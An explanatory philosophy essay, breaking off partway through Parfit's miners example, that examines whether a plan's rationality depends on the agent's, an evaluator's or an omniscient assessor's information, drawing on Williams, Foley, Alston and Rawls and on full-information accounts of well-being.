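# Whose information decides whether a plan is rational: the agent's or the evaluator's

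## A glass of petrol taken for gin, and Foley's account of perspectives

A plan is rational, roughly, if it is a sensible way for the planner to pursue their goals. That depends on what the planner takes the world to be like, and people differ in what they know, so a plan can look sound to the person who made it and disastrous to an observer. Decision theorists, economists and philosophers all call plans "rational" or "irrational", but they disagree about whose information the verdict should draw on. It could be what the agent (the person or machine that has to choose) believed, what the agent had evidence for, what the evaluator knows, or everything that is true.

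The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1979) introduced a much-used example in *Internal and external reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle that he believes contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams used the case to examine what it takes to have a reason for acting, asking whether the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, judges Williams's paper one of the most influential in ethics. The case can be used just as well to ask whether the man's plan is rational. The plan makes good sense given his belief that the bottle holds gin, but anyone who knows about the petrol can see that it is terrible.

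A few terms help distinguish the two verdicts. An *information state* is a set of possibilities with a probability for each, and one can rank plans relative to it. The *agent's information* is what the man believes, or has evidence for, when he pours. The *evaluator's information* is what the person judging his plan knows, which may be more or less than the man knows. An *omniscient assessor* is an imagined evaluator who knows every relevant fact, including how each plan would turn out. The *correct choice* is the option that is best given all the facts. Nobody disputes that the correct choice here is to leave the glass alone, but there is disagreement about whether the man who drinks is irrational.

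### One plan in three information states

Decision theory offers a simple way to score a plan relative to an information state. The *expected value* of a plan is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EV(p | I) = Σ_w P_I(w) × V(p, w)

Here p is the plan, I is the information state, and each w is a possible world, a complete way things might be. The drinker's case needs only two worlds, one with gin in the bottle and one with petrol. P_I(w) is the probability of w in I, and V(p, w) is how good it would be to carry out p in w, given what the agent wants. Suppose that drinking gin is worth +1 to the man, drinking petrol −50, and not drinking 0, and that the barman thinks somebody has swapped one bottle in ten.

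- The drinker, 99 percent sure of gin: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−50) = +0.49
- The barman, 90 percent sure of gin: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−50) = −4.1
- The omniscient assessor, who knows it is petrol: 1 × (−50) = −50

Not drinking scores 0 on every line, so drinking is the better plan in the drinker's information state and the worse one in the other two. The omniscient assessor is the limiting case of the formula, where the actual world has probability 1 and the sum equals the value of what would really happen.

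The break-even point is a chance of petrol of 1 in 51, a little under 2 percent. The drinker puts the chance below that and the barman puts it above, and they disagree about nothing else. Being 99 percent confident does not by itself make a plan sensible. If drinking petrol were worth −100 instead of −50, the drinker's own figures would give an expected value of −0.01, and he should not drink.

All three lines use the drinker's values, so the barman's score of −4.1 for the plan doesn't reflect any view of his own that people should drink less. Using the agent's values in this way is a common convention. Davies (2010), in *Decision Behavior*, a set of Stanford course notes, distinguishes three versions of rationality. The subjective version uses the evidence available to the agent and the agent's own understanding of the situation, the intersubjective version draws on a whole group of agents,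 and the objective version draws on everything that applies. All three judge an action by the goals of the agent who takes it.

Having more information than the agent does not guarantee a verdict closer to the truth, though. If this particular bottle had held gin, the omniscient assessor would score drinking at +1, and the drinker, who has never heard of any swapped bottles, would have chosen correctly. The barman, who knows more than the drinker, would still score the plan at −4.1 and advise against it. He would not be making a mistake, because with one bottle in ten full of petrol, drinking loses 4.1 per glass on average, but he would be advising this man against a drink that was in fact gin. The best-scoring plan and the correct choice are guaranteed to coincide only when the assessor has all the facts.

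### Whether the man has a reason to drink

Williams asked about reasons, and his answer divides the verdict into two parts. He started from a deliberately crude version of a view attributed to David Hume, which he called the sub-Humean model. On this model, someone has a reason to do something if doing it serves one of their desires. This could mean either that the act must really serve the desire or that the person need only believe it will. The two readings give different answers in the petrol case.

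The case for going by the agent's beliefs rests on explanation. If the man drinks the petrol, his desire for gin and his belief that this is gin explain what he did in the same way they would have if the bottle had held gin. Williams did not conclude from this that the man has a reason to drink the petrol. He found it very odd to say so, and natural to say that the man has no reason but thinks he has one. He also thought that going by belief would wrongly suggest that talk of an agent's reasons only explains behaviour and has no bearing on the agent's rationality.

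So he adopted the rule that a desire gives a person no reason for an act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to believe that the act is relevant to satisfying it. Under this rule, the drinker has no reason to drink, however one describes his desire. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, he has that desire only because he is wrong about the contents. If he wants to drink gin, the desire doesn't depend on a false belief, but drinking this will not satisfy it.

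Williams then added that the man who drinks is acting rationally "relative to his false belief". So the man can drink the petrol rationally even though he has no reason to drink it, because having a reason depends on the facts, while acting rationally can depend on what the agent believes the facts to be.

It follows that people can be wrong about their own reasons. The drinker thinks he has a reason when he does not, and somebody else may have one without knowing it, because they haven't learned a fact that would move them. Williams required the unknown fact to bear fairly closely and immediately on what the person is doing, though he did not try to say exactly how closely. A bottle of real gin in the cupboard behind the drinker might give him a reason to turn round. If there is a cheap case of gin in another town, it is more natural to say that he would have a reason to fetch it if he heard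 about it. So even a person's reasons, on Williams's account, do not depend on everything an omniscient assessor would know.

The words "internal" and "external" in the paper's title concern how reasons relate to the agent's wants, which is a separate issue from whose information counts. An internal reason depends on what the agent wants or cares about, while an external reason would hold whatever the agent wanted. Williams's example was Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insist that there is a reason for him to become a soldier, though he hates everything about military life. Williams doubted that any such claim is true, and Finlay thinks readers have universally misunderstood his argument on this point. The petrol case does not depend on that argument, because correcting the drinker's beliefs leaves his wants unchanged and only lets him see that this bottle will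 not satisfy them.

### Foley's account: a goal and a perspective

Williams used the phrase "relative to his false belief" only in passing. The American epistemologist Richard Foley built a general theory from the same idea in *The Theory of Epistemic Rationality* (1987) and *Working Without a Net* (1993). In a review of the second book, Kobes (1994) summarised Foley's view: to call a belief or action rational is to say that, from a certain perspective, it appears to satisfy certain of the person's goals. The theory treats a goal and a point of view on how to reach it as fundamental, rather than rules of reasoning or intellectual virtues. Foley thought we should recognise many notions of rationality, which differ in the goal and point of view they specify. On this *perspective-relative account*, a verdict of rationality is complete only once someone has specified a perspective and a goal.

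The goal can be everything the person cares about or one thing in particular. Foley's subject was belief, for which he used the narrow goal of now believing what is true and not believing what is false. A nervous host may sleep better for believing that the bottle in his cabinet holds gin. That belief would serve his goals taken together, but it might still be a poor way to meet the goal of having true beliefs.

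The perspective can be that of the experts in the person's community, an observer who knows the relevant facts, or the person himself after deep reflection. In the 1987 book, Foley set out three conceptions of when a means to a goal is rational to choose. A means is rational in the radically subjective sense if the person believes it will be effective, in the reflective subjective sense if he would believe this on reflection, and in the radically objective sense if it is effective. Alston (1989) quoted and then criticised these conceptions in *Foley's Theory of Epistemic Rationality*.

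In the formula above, a goal fixes V and a perspective fixes P_I. The drinker's plan is rational in the radically subjective sense, because he believes that drinking from this bottle will get him a gin and tonic, but irrational in the radically objective sense, because it will not. The reflective sense depends on what he would think after careful consideration. If the bottle came sealed from a shop, with the right label and a clear liquid inside, he would find nothing wrong with his reasoning and would go ahead. The barman, who knows about the swaps, stands in for the local expert.

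In 1987 Foley wrote that he did not think there was an answer to which of these conceptions is right, since each is plausible. He favoured the reflective subjective perspective for his own purpose, but said he had no argument that it was intrinsically more important than any other, and that his label for it, "purely epistemic", was a stipulation. Alston was surprised by this concession and pointed out that most of the book reads as though Foley had found *the* conception of epistemic rationality.

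Foley's purpose is clearest in his article *What am I to believe?*, which takes up the question Descartes asked himself at the start of the *Meditations*. It is a first-person question, asked by someone who wants general advice for himself on how to proceed intellectually. For that purpose it makes sense to favour the agent's perspective on reflection, because he has no other to work from. He can consult experts, but he has to judge for himself who they are, and he can't obtain all the facts just by wanting them. He can think harder, however, and the reflective perspective is the outlook he reaches by doing so. *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws*, in First Things, quotes a later book in which Foley described rationality as "living up to one's own deepest intellectual convictions and standards". He accepted that even a brain in a vat, with massively unreliable opinions about everything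 around it, could be rational in this sense.

Foley did not mean the verdict as praise or blame. In a passage that Alston cites, he wrote that to call someone's belief epistemically irrational is not to say that the person has been a worse epistemic agent than he might have been. So the perspective that suits self-guidance is not automatically the right one for criticism, and a critic needs a further argument to show that someone with an irrational belief is at fault.

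Alston gives the fullest treatment of the other purposes. He accepted Foley's claim that no conception is simply correct, and went through the reasons people want to evaluate a belief. Someone who wants to know whether there is life on other planets cares about whether the belief is true and hardly at all about the believer. Someone wondering what a person should conclude, before she has made up her mind, wants to know what her available evidence supports. An employer choosing between candidates for an executive post wants to know whether they habitually form beliefs on good grounds, so a lucky guess counts against a candidate even when it turns out to be right. The same goes for plans, since a doctor treating the drinker needs to know what was in the glass, while a bar thinking of hiring him needs to know whether he checks bottles.

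Alston ranked Foley's reflective perspective second from bottom for how much it tells us about getting to the truth, above only the question of whether the person thinks his own belief acceptable. People could reflect on their beliefs and still be wrong about nearly everything. He added that the reflective verdict is no easier to reach than the others, because an evaluator has to work out where a long and highly artificial course of thought would have ended, when usually nobody has gone through it. This second point applies fully to plans. A barman can check a bottle far more easily than he can establish what a customer would have thought after an hour's careful reflection.

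Alston's ranking carries over less well, because it assumes that the evaluator is interested in truth, which is often not the case. Someone who wants to explain why the man drank, or to predict whether he will pour a second glass for a friend, gets the most help from what the man believes at that moment, the conception Alston put last. Williams made the same point about explanation. Alston has shown that the reflective perspective serves one important purpose poorly, which is a good reason to choose a perspective to suit the purpose, but not to drop the reflective one altogether.

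### When the belief is unreasonable

So far the drinker has only been unlucky. Another man found his bottle on a garage shelf. It smells of fuel, and the owner of the garage once told him she keeps petrol in old gin bottles. Suppose that, on a fair reading of this evidence, the chance of petrol is 60 percent. He is still 99 percent sure it is gin, because he trusts his instinct about bottles.

"The agent's information" now has two meanings that give opposite results. On the *belief version* it is what he believes, and drinking scores +0.49, as it did for the first man. On the *evidence version* it is what he has evidence for, and drinking scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−50) = −29.6. Economists' usual definition matches the evidence version, at least officially. According to the textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a choice is rational if rational preferences and rational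 beliefs govern it, and this man's belief is not rational.

Foley's reflective perspective falls somewhere in between. If the man is merely in a hurry, a minute's thought would make him notice the smell, and he would not drink. But he may have thought about it at length and still trust his feeling for bottles over his sense of smell. Reflection can correct carelessness, but it can do little about bad standards because it relies on them. Alston gives a case of this kind, in which a woman has inordinate confidence in her powers of intuition and no amount of reflection would lead her to give up her bad grounds.

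Plantinga, in *Bayesian Coherentism and Rationality*, took this to the extreme with an example from Descartes. Because of a brain lesion, a man believes his head is a hollow ball of thin glass. He wraps it in cotton batting, puts an outsize football helmet over it and refuses to walk under oak trees when the acorns are falling. Given his belief, these precautions are sensible, and if no reflection would shake the belief, it passes Foley's test as well. Plantinga was addressing a different question. He wanted to show that passing Foley's test does not give a belief what it needs to amount to knowledge, and he noted that Foley never claimed it did. But the example also shows how weak the belief version is as a test of plans, since for any plan, however bizarre, some belief would make it rational.

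The belief version still has the merit of locating the fault correctly. The man in the helmet reasons flawlessly from what he believes to what he should do. Telling him that his plan is irrational invites him to look for an error in his planning, when he needs help with the belief. The evidence version gives the more natural verdict, that he is behaving irrationally, but it does not distinguish a mistake about the world from a mistake about what to do in it. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) defend a dualism that makes room for both verdicts. Structural rationality is having attitudes that fit together, and substantive rationality is responding to reasons. The man in the helmet and the man in the garage both do well on structure but fail on substance.

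An agent can also have good evidence without using it. Alston discussed a case due to Roderick Firth in which Holmes and Watson have the same evidence that a coachman is guilty. Holmes infers the coachman's guilt from that evidence, while Watson believes it because he thinks coachmen have criminal tendencies. Similarly, a third drinker might have a sealed bottle from a reputable shop in front of him, ignore it, and pour because his horoscope promised him a good evening. His evidence supports the plan, so the plan passes on the evidence version, but he shouldn't be trusted to judge the next bottle. An evaluator can ignore the horoscope if she cares only whether this plan was a good one to carry out, but not if she has to decide how much to rely on the planner.

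### The mind alone, or also what the agent knows

The evidence version depends on what evidence is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think a person's evidence consists of how things seem to them, together with their memories and other beliefs, so two people who are exactly alike "on the inside" always have the same evidence. Others think a person's evidence consists of what they know. Since knowledge requires truth, two people could then be alike on the inside but have different evidence, because one of them is right and the other is not.

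In *Being More Realistic About Reasons*, Littlejohn uses "Standard Mentalism" for the view that what is rational for one person cannot be irrational for another with a duplicate mind. Its best-known opponent is Timothy Williamson, who identifies a person's evidence with what the person knows; Littlejohn describes him as rejecting the view "in a way". Errol Lord and Benjamin Kiesewetter want to keep Standard Mentalism and combine it with two other attractive claims. One is that reasons for acting are typically ordinary facts about the situation, such as that somebody made a promise. The other is that reasons and rationality always require the same thing, which would explain why it matters whether we are rational.

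A case from John Broome seems to prove that the three claims are inconsistent. Agnes gets a plate of fish that looks delicious and that she knows is high in protein and low in cholesterol. She does not know that it contains salmonella. If reasons are facts, her weightiest reason is a reason not to eat it. Yet it would be irrational for her to throw the fish away, because her perspective is the same as that of someone with a good piece of fish. The petrol drinker is in the same position, and Williams gave him two verdicts, whereas Lord and Kiesewetter want to give Agnes only one.

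They do this by holding that the only facts that help determine what a person ought to do are those the person is in a position to know. Agnes is in no position to know about the salmonella, so it doesn't count, and the remaining facts favour eating. One motive for this restriction is that reasons should be able to guide people. Judith Jarvis Thomson described someone who flips a switch and, through a chain of events nobody could have foreseen, burns a neighbour. Thomson held that this person ought not to have flipped it. Lord objected that in such a case a person could do what they ought only by luck, not for the right reason. Other support comes from cases where the plan that seems right is one the agent knows is not the best available.

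Littlejohn objects that no filter can do what Lord and Kiesewetter need, because each is either too strict or too slack. Suppose Anna and Ben are exactly alike on the inside, and each is 99 percent sure that the bottle in front of them holds gin. Anna's does, and she knows it, but Ben's holds petrol. Each could have a beer instead, worth +0.6. Now suppose the filter admits every fact they are in a position to know. Anna knows that hers is gin, so drinking it is worth the full +1 for her, more than the beer. Ben cannot know that his is gin, because it isn't. If what he does know, such as that the bottle has the right label, supports gin to 99 percent, drinking scores +0.49 and the beer is better. The facts available to them therefore support different plans. But because they are alike on the inside, Standard Mentalism does not allow a plan to be rational for one and irrational for the other.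 This filter is too slack, because whichever plan is rational, either Anna or Ben has reasons to do something else.

One could tighten it to admit only facts about how things seem. Anna and Ben would then have the same reasons, and both should have the beer. But the gin in Anna's glass, which she knows is there, would no longer count in favour of drinking it. Reasons would no longer be ordinary facts about the situation, so the second of the three claims would have to be given up. Littlejohn put the general lesson as a dilemma: either rationality crowds out reasons, or the reasons will make unreasonable demands.

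The dispute affects how plans are judged less often than its difficulty suggests. Lord and Kiesewetter count Agnes's meal as rational, and no one expects her to detect salmonella by looking. The theories disagree about a plan only when the gap between knowing something and being in a state just like knowing it is large enough to change how the plans rank, and the price of the beer was chosen to make it that large. But the dispute shows that "the agent's information" is not a neutral starting point, because an evaluator who uses the evidence version has already taken a side on whether Anna and Ben have the same evidence.

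### Was it simply rational?

The perspective-relative account can look like a way of dodging the question. If someone asks whether it was rational for the man to drink the petrol, the answer is that it was rational relative to his beliefs, but not relative to the barman's information or to the facts. The questioner may object that he wanted to know whether it was rational, full stop, and on this account there seems to be no such thing to know.

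Foley's defenders can reply that the question is incomplete, like asking whether the church is on the left. It is on the left for people coming up the hill and on the right for people coming down. Nobody concludes that the church's position is a matter of taste or that the two groups disagree. Likewise, +0.49 and −50 answer different questions, and both are right. Once the perspective and the goal are fixed, the answer is not arbitrary. The drinker who believes there is a 1 percent chance of petrol, and values drinking petrol at −100, makes a mistake relative to his own beliefs if he drinks.

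Some plans are irrational from every perspective. Suppose the barman offers the same pour from the same bottle at two prices, and the man, who would rather keep his money, pays the higher one. Paying more leaves him slightly worse off whether the bottle holds gin or petrol. When one plan has a lower value than another in every possible world, its expected value is also lower, whatever probabilities one assigns to those worlds, because expected value is a weighted average of the values in them. Given his goals, paying extra is therefore irrational relative to his information, the barman's and the omniscient assessor's. This is as close to "simply irrational" as the account gets. Most bad plans don't qualify, because they would have turned out well in some possible world, as drinking from the bottle would have if it had held gin.

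*Pluralism about rationality in economics* (DesRoches and Wells, 2019) explains why there seems to be a further fact. Theorists build a concept of rationality for a limited purpose, and it then tends to spread until both its users and its critics take it for the definition of rationality itself. The paper recommends keeping each concept attached to the theory it was built for. This seems a fair description of how expected value on the agent's beliefs came to be treated as rationality itself in much of social science, but it doesn't prove that there is no single standard, since people can believe in one for bad reasons and still be right.

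Ordinary speech does not settle it either. Williams felt the need to add "relative to his false belief" when calling the drinker rational, which suggests that "rational" alone might have misled his readers. Alston, writing about belief, found the objective reading more natural in most contexts. He would feel misled if someone told him what it was rational for a certain person to believe about an investment, but had judged this by that person's own weird standards. I expect many people would hear "it was rational of him to drink it" the other way, as a remark about the man's state of mind. When the difference matters, it helps to say whose information the verdict uses.

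The reply leaves a worry about authority. Lord treats it as a truism that you should be rational, and that "should" does not sound relative to anything. If the man's plan gets one verdict relative to his beliefs and another relative to the facts, we can still ask which verdict he ought to follow. He can't choose between them as he pours, because he doesn't know about the −50. The barman can, when deciding what to tell him, and so can the man's family afterwards, when deciding whether to call him a fool. *Objectivism* is the view that what an agent ought to do depends on all the facts, known or unknown, so an objectivist will say that he ought not to have drunk it, however sensible he was. *Perspectivism* is the view that what an agent ought to do depends on the agent's information, so a perspectivist will say that he ought to have drunk it. Both can accept all of Foley's account of the word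 "rational" and still disagree about what the man ought to have done.

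## A life plan chosen with full knowledge

A plan for a whole life depends on thousands of facts that nobody has when making it, such as how long the planner's health will last and what she will enjoy at fifty. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the American political philosopher John Rawls (1999) addressed this problem by distinguishing two senses of "rational". A life plan can be rational given complete knowledge or rational given the information the person had. Rawls used each sense for a different purpose.

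Rawls held that the rational plan of life for a person determines her good, and he needed the idea of a plan chosen with full knowledge to say which plan that is. A life plan in his sense is a hierarchy of smaller plans, fairly definite for the near future and vague for later periods. The person fills in the details as she learns more.

### How Rawls picks out the rational plan

His definition has two stages. First, the plan must satisfy the principles of rational choice, applied to all the relevant features of the person's situation. Rawls starts with three:

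- Effective means: achieve a given aim at the least cost, or get as much of it as possible from given means.
- Inclusiveness: prefer a plan that achieves everything another plan would and something more. If a traveller can do in Paris all that she wants to do in Rome, and other things besides, she should go to Paris.
- Greater likelihood: if two plans serve roughly the same aims, prefer the one that gives some of them a better chance and none of them a worse one.

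A person can apply what Rawls called counting principles by counting aims and estimating chances, without asking how much she wants each thing. For that reason, the principles often fail to settle which plan she should choose. For example, neither a career in music nor a career in law includes everything the other offers. The principles then leave a set of plans that are each better than any plan outside the set, but none better than another within it.

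At the second stage, the rational plan is the one the person would choose from this set with "full deliberative rationality", fully aware of the relevant facts and after thinking carefully about the consequences. Rawls adapted this from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who described a person's future good as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to them and adequately imagined what those consequences would be like. This chooser makes no errors of reasoning and has no misconceptions about what they really want. No real person chooses like this, and Rawls stressed that the definition is hypothetical.

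Someone who knows what each plan would lead to has no probabilities to compare, so the principle of greater likelihood cannot help them choose. It helps only people with incomplete information, and Rawls had a separate standard for them.

### Two verdicts on a violinist

In Rawls's terms, the plan that someone would adopt with full information is the *objectively rational* plan for her, and it determines her real good. Usually she does not know which plan that is. If she does as well as a rational person can with the information available, her plan is *subjectively rational*. This second standard uses the agent's information in something like the evidence version, because Rawls rules out hasty and fallacious inferences. The plan of the man who trusted his instinct about bottles over the smell of fuel would therefore not be subjectively rational.

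Suppose Ruth, at 22, has to choose between a career as a violinist and one as a lawyer. When she is 32, a rare illness will take away the fine control of her hands. It affects one person in a thousand, no test can predict it, and nobody in her family has had it. She could keep working as a lawyer with the illness. The invented figures below represent how good each life would be for her, by her own standards.

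| Plan | She stays healthy | She falls ill at 32 | Expected value on Ruth's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the violin for as long as she can | 100 | 20 | 99.92 |
| Go into law now | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Play until 30, then retrain in law | 60 | 80 | 60.02 |

On Ruth's information, playing the violin for as long as she can is easily the best of the three plans, so it is subjectively rational. Given all the facts, it is the worst. The objectively rational plan is to play until 30 and then retrain, even though that plan ranks last on her information.

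Rawls would have distrusted such precise numbers. He thought the rule of maximising expected satisfaction gives no explicit procedure for making up one's mind, because the agent still has to judge how much she wants each thing. Here the gaps are wide enough that rough estimates would give the same result. With these values, the violin remains Ruth's best plan until the chance of illness reaches 37.5 percent.

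When the illness comes, Ruth may bitterly regret having followed her plan. Rawls allowed for such regret, but said it would not come from thinking her choice was open to criticism. She did what seemed best at the time, and she had no way of knowing that another plan was better. "There is no cause for self-reproach", he wrote. His guiding principle was that a rational person acts so that she need never blame herself, however her plans work out. He compared this to a duty between people, in that the self at one time should not be able to complain about what the self at another time did. At 40, Ruth has no such complaint about what she did at 22.

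The principle allows risks, but Rawls asked that they be worth taking, so that a person can still stand by her choice if the worst she had reason to foresee happens. If a doctor had put the chance of illness at 20 percent, the violin would still have scored 84, and Ruth could have lost her career with nothing to reproach herself for. If her mother and grandmother had both had the illness and the chance had been 60 percent, the violin would have scored 52, less than either alternative. If she had chosen it anyway because she disliked thinking about the risk, her plan would not have been subjectively rational. If she had then stayed healthy, it would still have been the objectively rational plan, but only by luck.

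Deliberating also takes time and effort, and Rawls did not require Ruth to keep at it until she found the best plan available. She should deliberate only until further thought is no longer worth the trouble, and she may settle for a satisfactory plan. He saw nothing irrational even in a dislike of deliberating, provided she accepts the consequences. The dislike becomes irrational when it leads her into trouble that she would admit, on reflection, she should have thought ahead to avoid.

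So for Rawls, the objective verdict is about what would have been good for Ruth, and the subjective verdict is about whether she has anything to blame herself for. This fits Foley's advice to choose the perspective to suit the purpose, although Rawls needed only two.

### What the informed self wants the actual self to want

Full information changes what a person needs as well as what she knows. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong about how an AI system might work out what people value, gives an example. Someone wants to see a film but does not know when it starts, so she would benefit from looking up the times. A fully informed version of her already knows the times and does not want to look them up. If what is good for her is whatever the informed version would want for herself, then neither looking up the times nor learning anything else is good for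 her.

Rawls's own principle of postponement runs into this difficulty. It tells people to keep their options open until they have a clear view of the relevant facts. A chooser with full information has that view from the start, so she would never postpone anything, though it might be very sensible for Ruth, at 22, to keep up a second subject.

The philosopher Peter Railton avoided the problem by changing the question put to the informed self. On his account, as quoted by Loeb (1995), a person's good is what he would "want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information, and without errors of reasoning. The informed self, often written A+, says what the actual person, A, should want in A's position, instead of choosing for herself. Since A doesn't know when the film starts, A+ can want her to look it up. Rosati (1995) calls the whole family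 of theories, from Sidgwick and Rawls to Railton, "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

The repair works only if we also specify how much of A's ignorance remains. A+ knows that the film starts at half past seven, and she could simply want A to turn up then, which would save A the trouble of checking. More is at stake for Ruth. Her informed self knows about the illness and would want her to give up the violin at 30, but that is the worst of the three plans given what Ruth herself knows. Her informed self would therefore want her to have an irrational desire.

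Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that this cannot be right. My informed self cannot want me to want what it would be irrational for me to want, so I must be able to acquire the recommended desire rationally. What my informed self can reasonably want me to want therefore depends on what information it could reliably convey to me. If Ruth's informed self could send her a letter with the diagnosis, it could recommend retraining. Without the letter, it could recommend nothing better than the violin, and the objective standard would be no different from the subjective one.

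David Sobel suggested a helpful change of wording in a note for the BEARS review service. He wrote that the best accounts of this kind concern what the informed agent wants her uninformed counterpart to want, "or perhaps better, to have". Ruth's informed self can want her to have the life in which she retrains at 30 without wanting her to desire it at 22, when she can see no reason to. On this version, it would be good for Ruth to leave the violin at 30 but irrational for her to plan on it, which matches Rawls's two verdicts.

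### Why facts the person lacks should count

It isn't obvious why the desires of someone so well informed should decide what is good for the person who lacks the information. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) answers a challenge on this point from the philosopher David Enoch. Enoch observed that it makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm. Likewise, if people's desires make things good for them, there seems to be no reason to inform those desires first. And if informed desires are better because they detect what is good, then something other than desire makes it good. *Ideal Decisions* (2005), a blog post, compares this to the Euthyphro dilemma, the old puzzle about whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because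 they love it.

Sobel replied that information matters even if nothing is good independently of desire. His example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. In a sense, she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. If she would still want the marriage after learning what it would really be like, then she wants the marriage itself. The informed self therefore needs ordinary facts about what each option would be like, not facts about which option is good.

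This seems a good answer to Enoch, but it raises the standard that the informed self has to meet. The petrol drinker only needed to know what was in the bottle, but someone choosing between lives needs what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". Sobel accepted that an idealisation that can't guarantee such a forecast loses this rationale.

### Whether one person could know every life

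Fifteen years earlier, Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had called the approach unworkable. He argued that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another as she otherwise would have. In his example, someone who has already had many first kisses cannot find out what another possible first kiss would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone. Ruth's informed self has the same problem. Ruth's years with the violin are happy partly because she expects them to continue, and nobody can experience them that way while knowing that they end at 32.

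The informed self might instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life, alongside thousands of others, may be very unlike having lived it, so the person who finally compares the lives may misjudge them. He added that the process might drive her mad. He also pointed out that a person's outlook changes over the years, so her informed selves at different times may give conflicting advice. Finally, an informed self used to a far richer existence might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

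The last of these objections is the weakest, since it assumes that the informed self sees an ordinary life as a loss compared with her own. One commenter on the LessWrong post noted that people typically feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains, and suggested an adviser who ranks lives by how the original person would experience them. Such an adviser has no reason to recommend death merely because she is better off herself. The problem of many voices is harder to answer. The post suggests having different informed versions of the person vote and bargain in a kind of parliament, which yields a single answer without requiring anyone to live every life. But it concedes that no member could compare her own life with all the others, and that this might rule out the parliament as a definition of what is good for a person, though not as a rough method of finding it out.

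The most direct reply to the two claims about experience is that a judge can know what a life is like without taking up its point of view. *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the debate by the writer gwern, cites a doctoral thesis by Anton Tupa, who made this reply and could not see how knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. The survey also describes Stephen Campbell's proposal to compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Parents, doctors and careers advisers often make good judgments about lives they have not led, which supports a rough ranking more than a perfect forecast.

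Rosati questions the adviser's authority as well as her knowledge. Full-information theories require the adviser to compare all of a person's possible lives, but how a life looks depends on the character of the person judging it. No single character seems able to appreciate the contemplative life as a monk does and the trading floor as a trader does. Rosati also held, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper, that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. If full information turned Ruth into a very different person, Ruth could fairly ask why that person's preferences should bind her. Ruth may also have ideals about who to become that conflict with her present motives, and Rosati thought the theory did not properly account for these. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals can count among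 her motives, so the informed self would consider them. This reply addresses the objection about ideals, but not the objection that the informed Ruth may be a very different person.

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more concrete procedure, in which a person calls the relevant information to mind repeatedly and vividly and sees which desires survive. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objected that there is more than one way to do this vividly. Ruth can think of her illness as a statistic or picture her own hand shaking on the strings, and the two may affect her differently, though the fact is the same. Sobel's idea of a forecast partly answers this objection, because a representation is better the closer it comes to what the experience would be like for her. It helps much less with things she may care about but will never experience, such as what happens to her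 students after her death.

Brandt also limited the information to publicly accessible evidence and the science of the person's day. Loeb objected that this makes what is good for someone depend implausibly on when she lives. A smoker in 1920 and a smoker in 2020 might have the same tastes and the same lungs, yet smoking could pass the test only for the first. Without the limit, Loeb's other objection applies, that learning enough would take lifetimes and the verdict might change with each new piece of information. Gwern's survey answers that these are limits on human beings, which a hypothetical adviser need not share. Such an adviser avoids this second objection, but each limit removed makes her less like the person she advises, which makes Rosati's objection more serious.

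### Comparisons that need less than omniscience

In a 1999 paper quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, the philosopher Mark Murphy suggested that a theory that requires less information might escape these criticisms. Such theories already exist. Williams, for example, asked only that the agent's false beliefs be corrected. Another option is to accept that some lives cannot be ranked against each other. If some of Ruth's informed selves would recommend music and others law, and nothing favours one group over the other, then perhaps neither life is better for her. Rawls assumed that there is exactly one plan a person would choose with full deliberative rationality, but said in a footnote that he did so for simplicity.

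*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* instead gives up the idea of a single standpoint for comparing lives. It argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while leading it, and that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant. This removes the need for a judge who has lived every life. But a person can be content with a life because she has never learned what she was missing, and informed desires were supposed to correct that kind of mistake.

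In 2009 Sobel still thought informed desires were the most plausible basis for an account of well-being, though he granted that serious criticisms remained unanswered. *On the limits of idealized values* is more sceptical. It doubts that any idealised self sets a privileged standard, but it too accepts that people can be mistaken about how to get what they already value.

How far these objections apply to Ruth depends on which plans we compare. Playing on and retraining at 30 are the same life for eight years, and after that they differ mainly in whether she has another profession when her hands fail. An assessor needs to know only about the illness to see that retraining is better, so the objections don't undermine the verdict that she followed the wrong plan. They do still apply to the question of whether eight years of music followed by law would also have been better for her than law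 from the start (80 against 70 in the table), because that compares two kinds of life.

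## Ten miners in one of two shafts

At 22, Ruth had every reason to think the violin would turn out to be her best plan, and the man with the gin bottle thought much the same about his drink, but both were unlucky. Sometimes, though, a person knows while choosing that the sensible plan is not the best one. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the standard example in an unpublished 1988 paper, crediting a footnote in a 1980 book by Donald Regan. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) made the example widely known, and focuses mainly on what it shows about the words "if" and "ought".

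Ten miners are underground, either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody at the surface knows which. Flood water is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft but not both. If they block the shaft the miners are in, all ten survive. If they block the other one, all the water runs into the miners' shaft and drowns them. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner dies. The table gives the number of survivors in each case, and the average for each option if the rescuers think the two shafts are equally likely.

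| Plan | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
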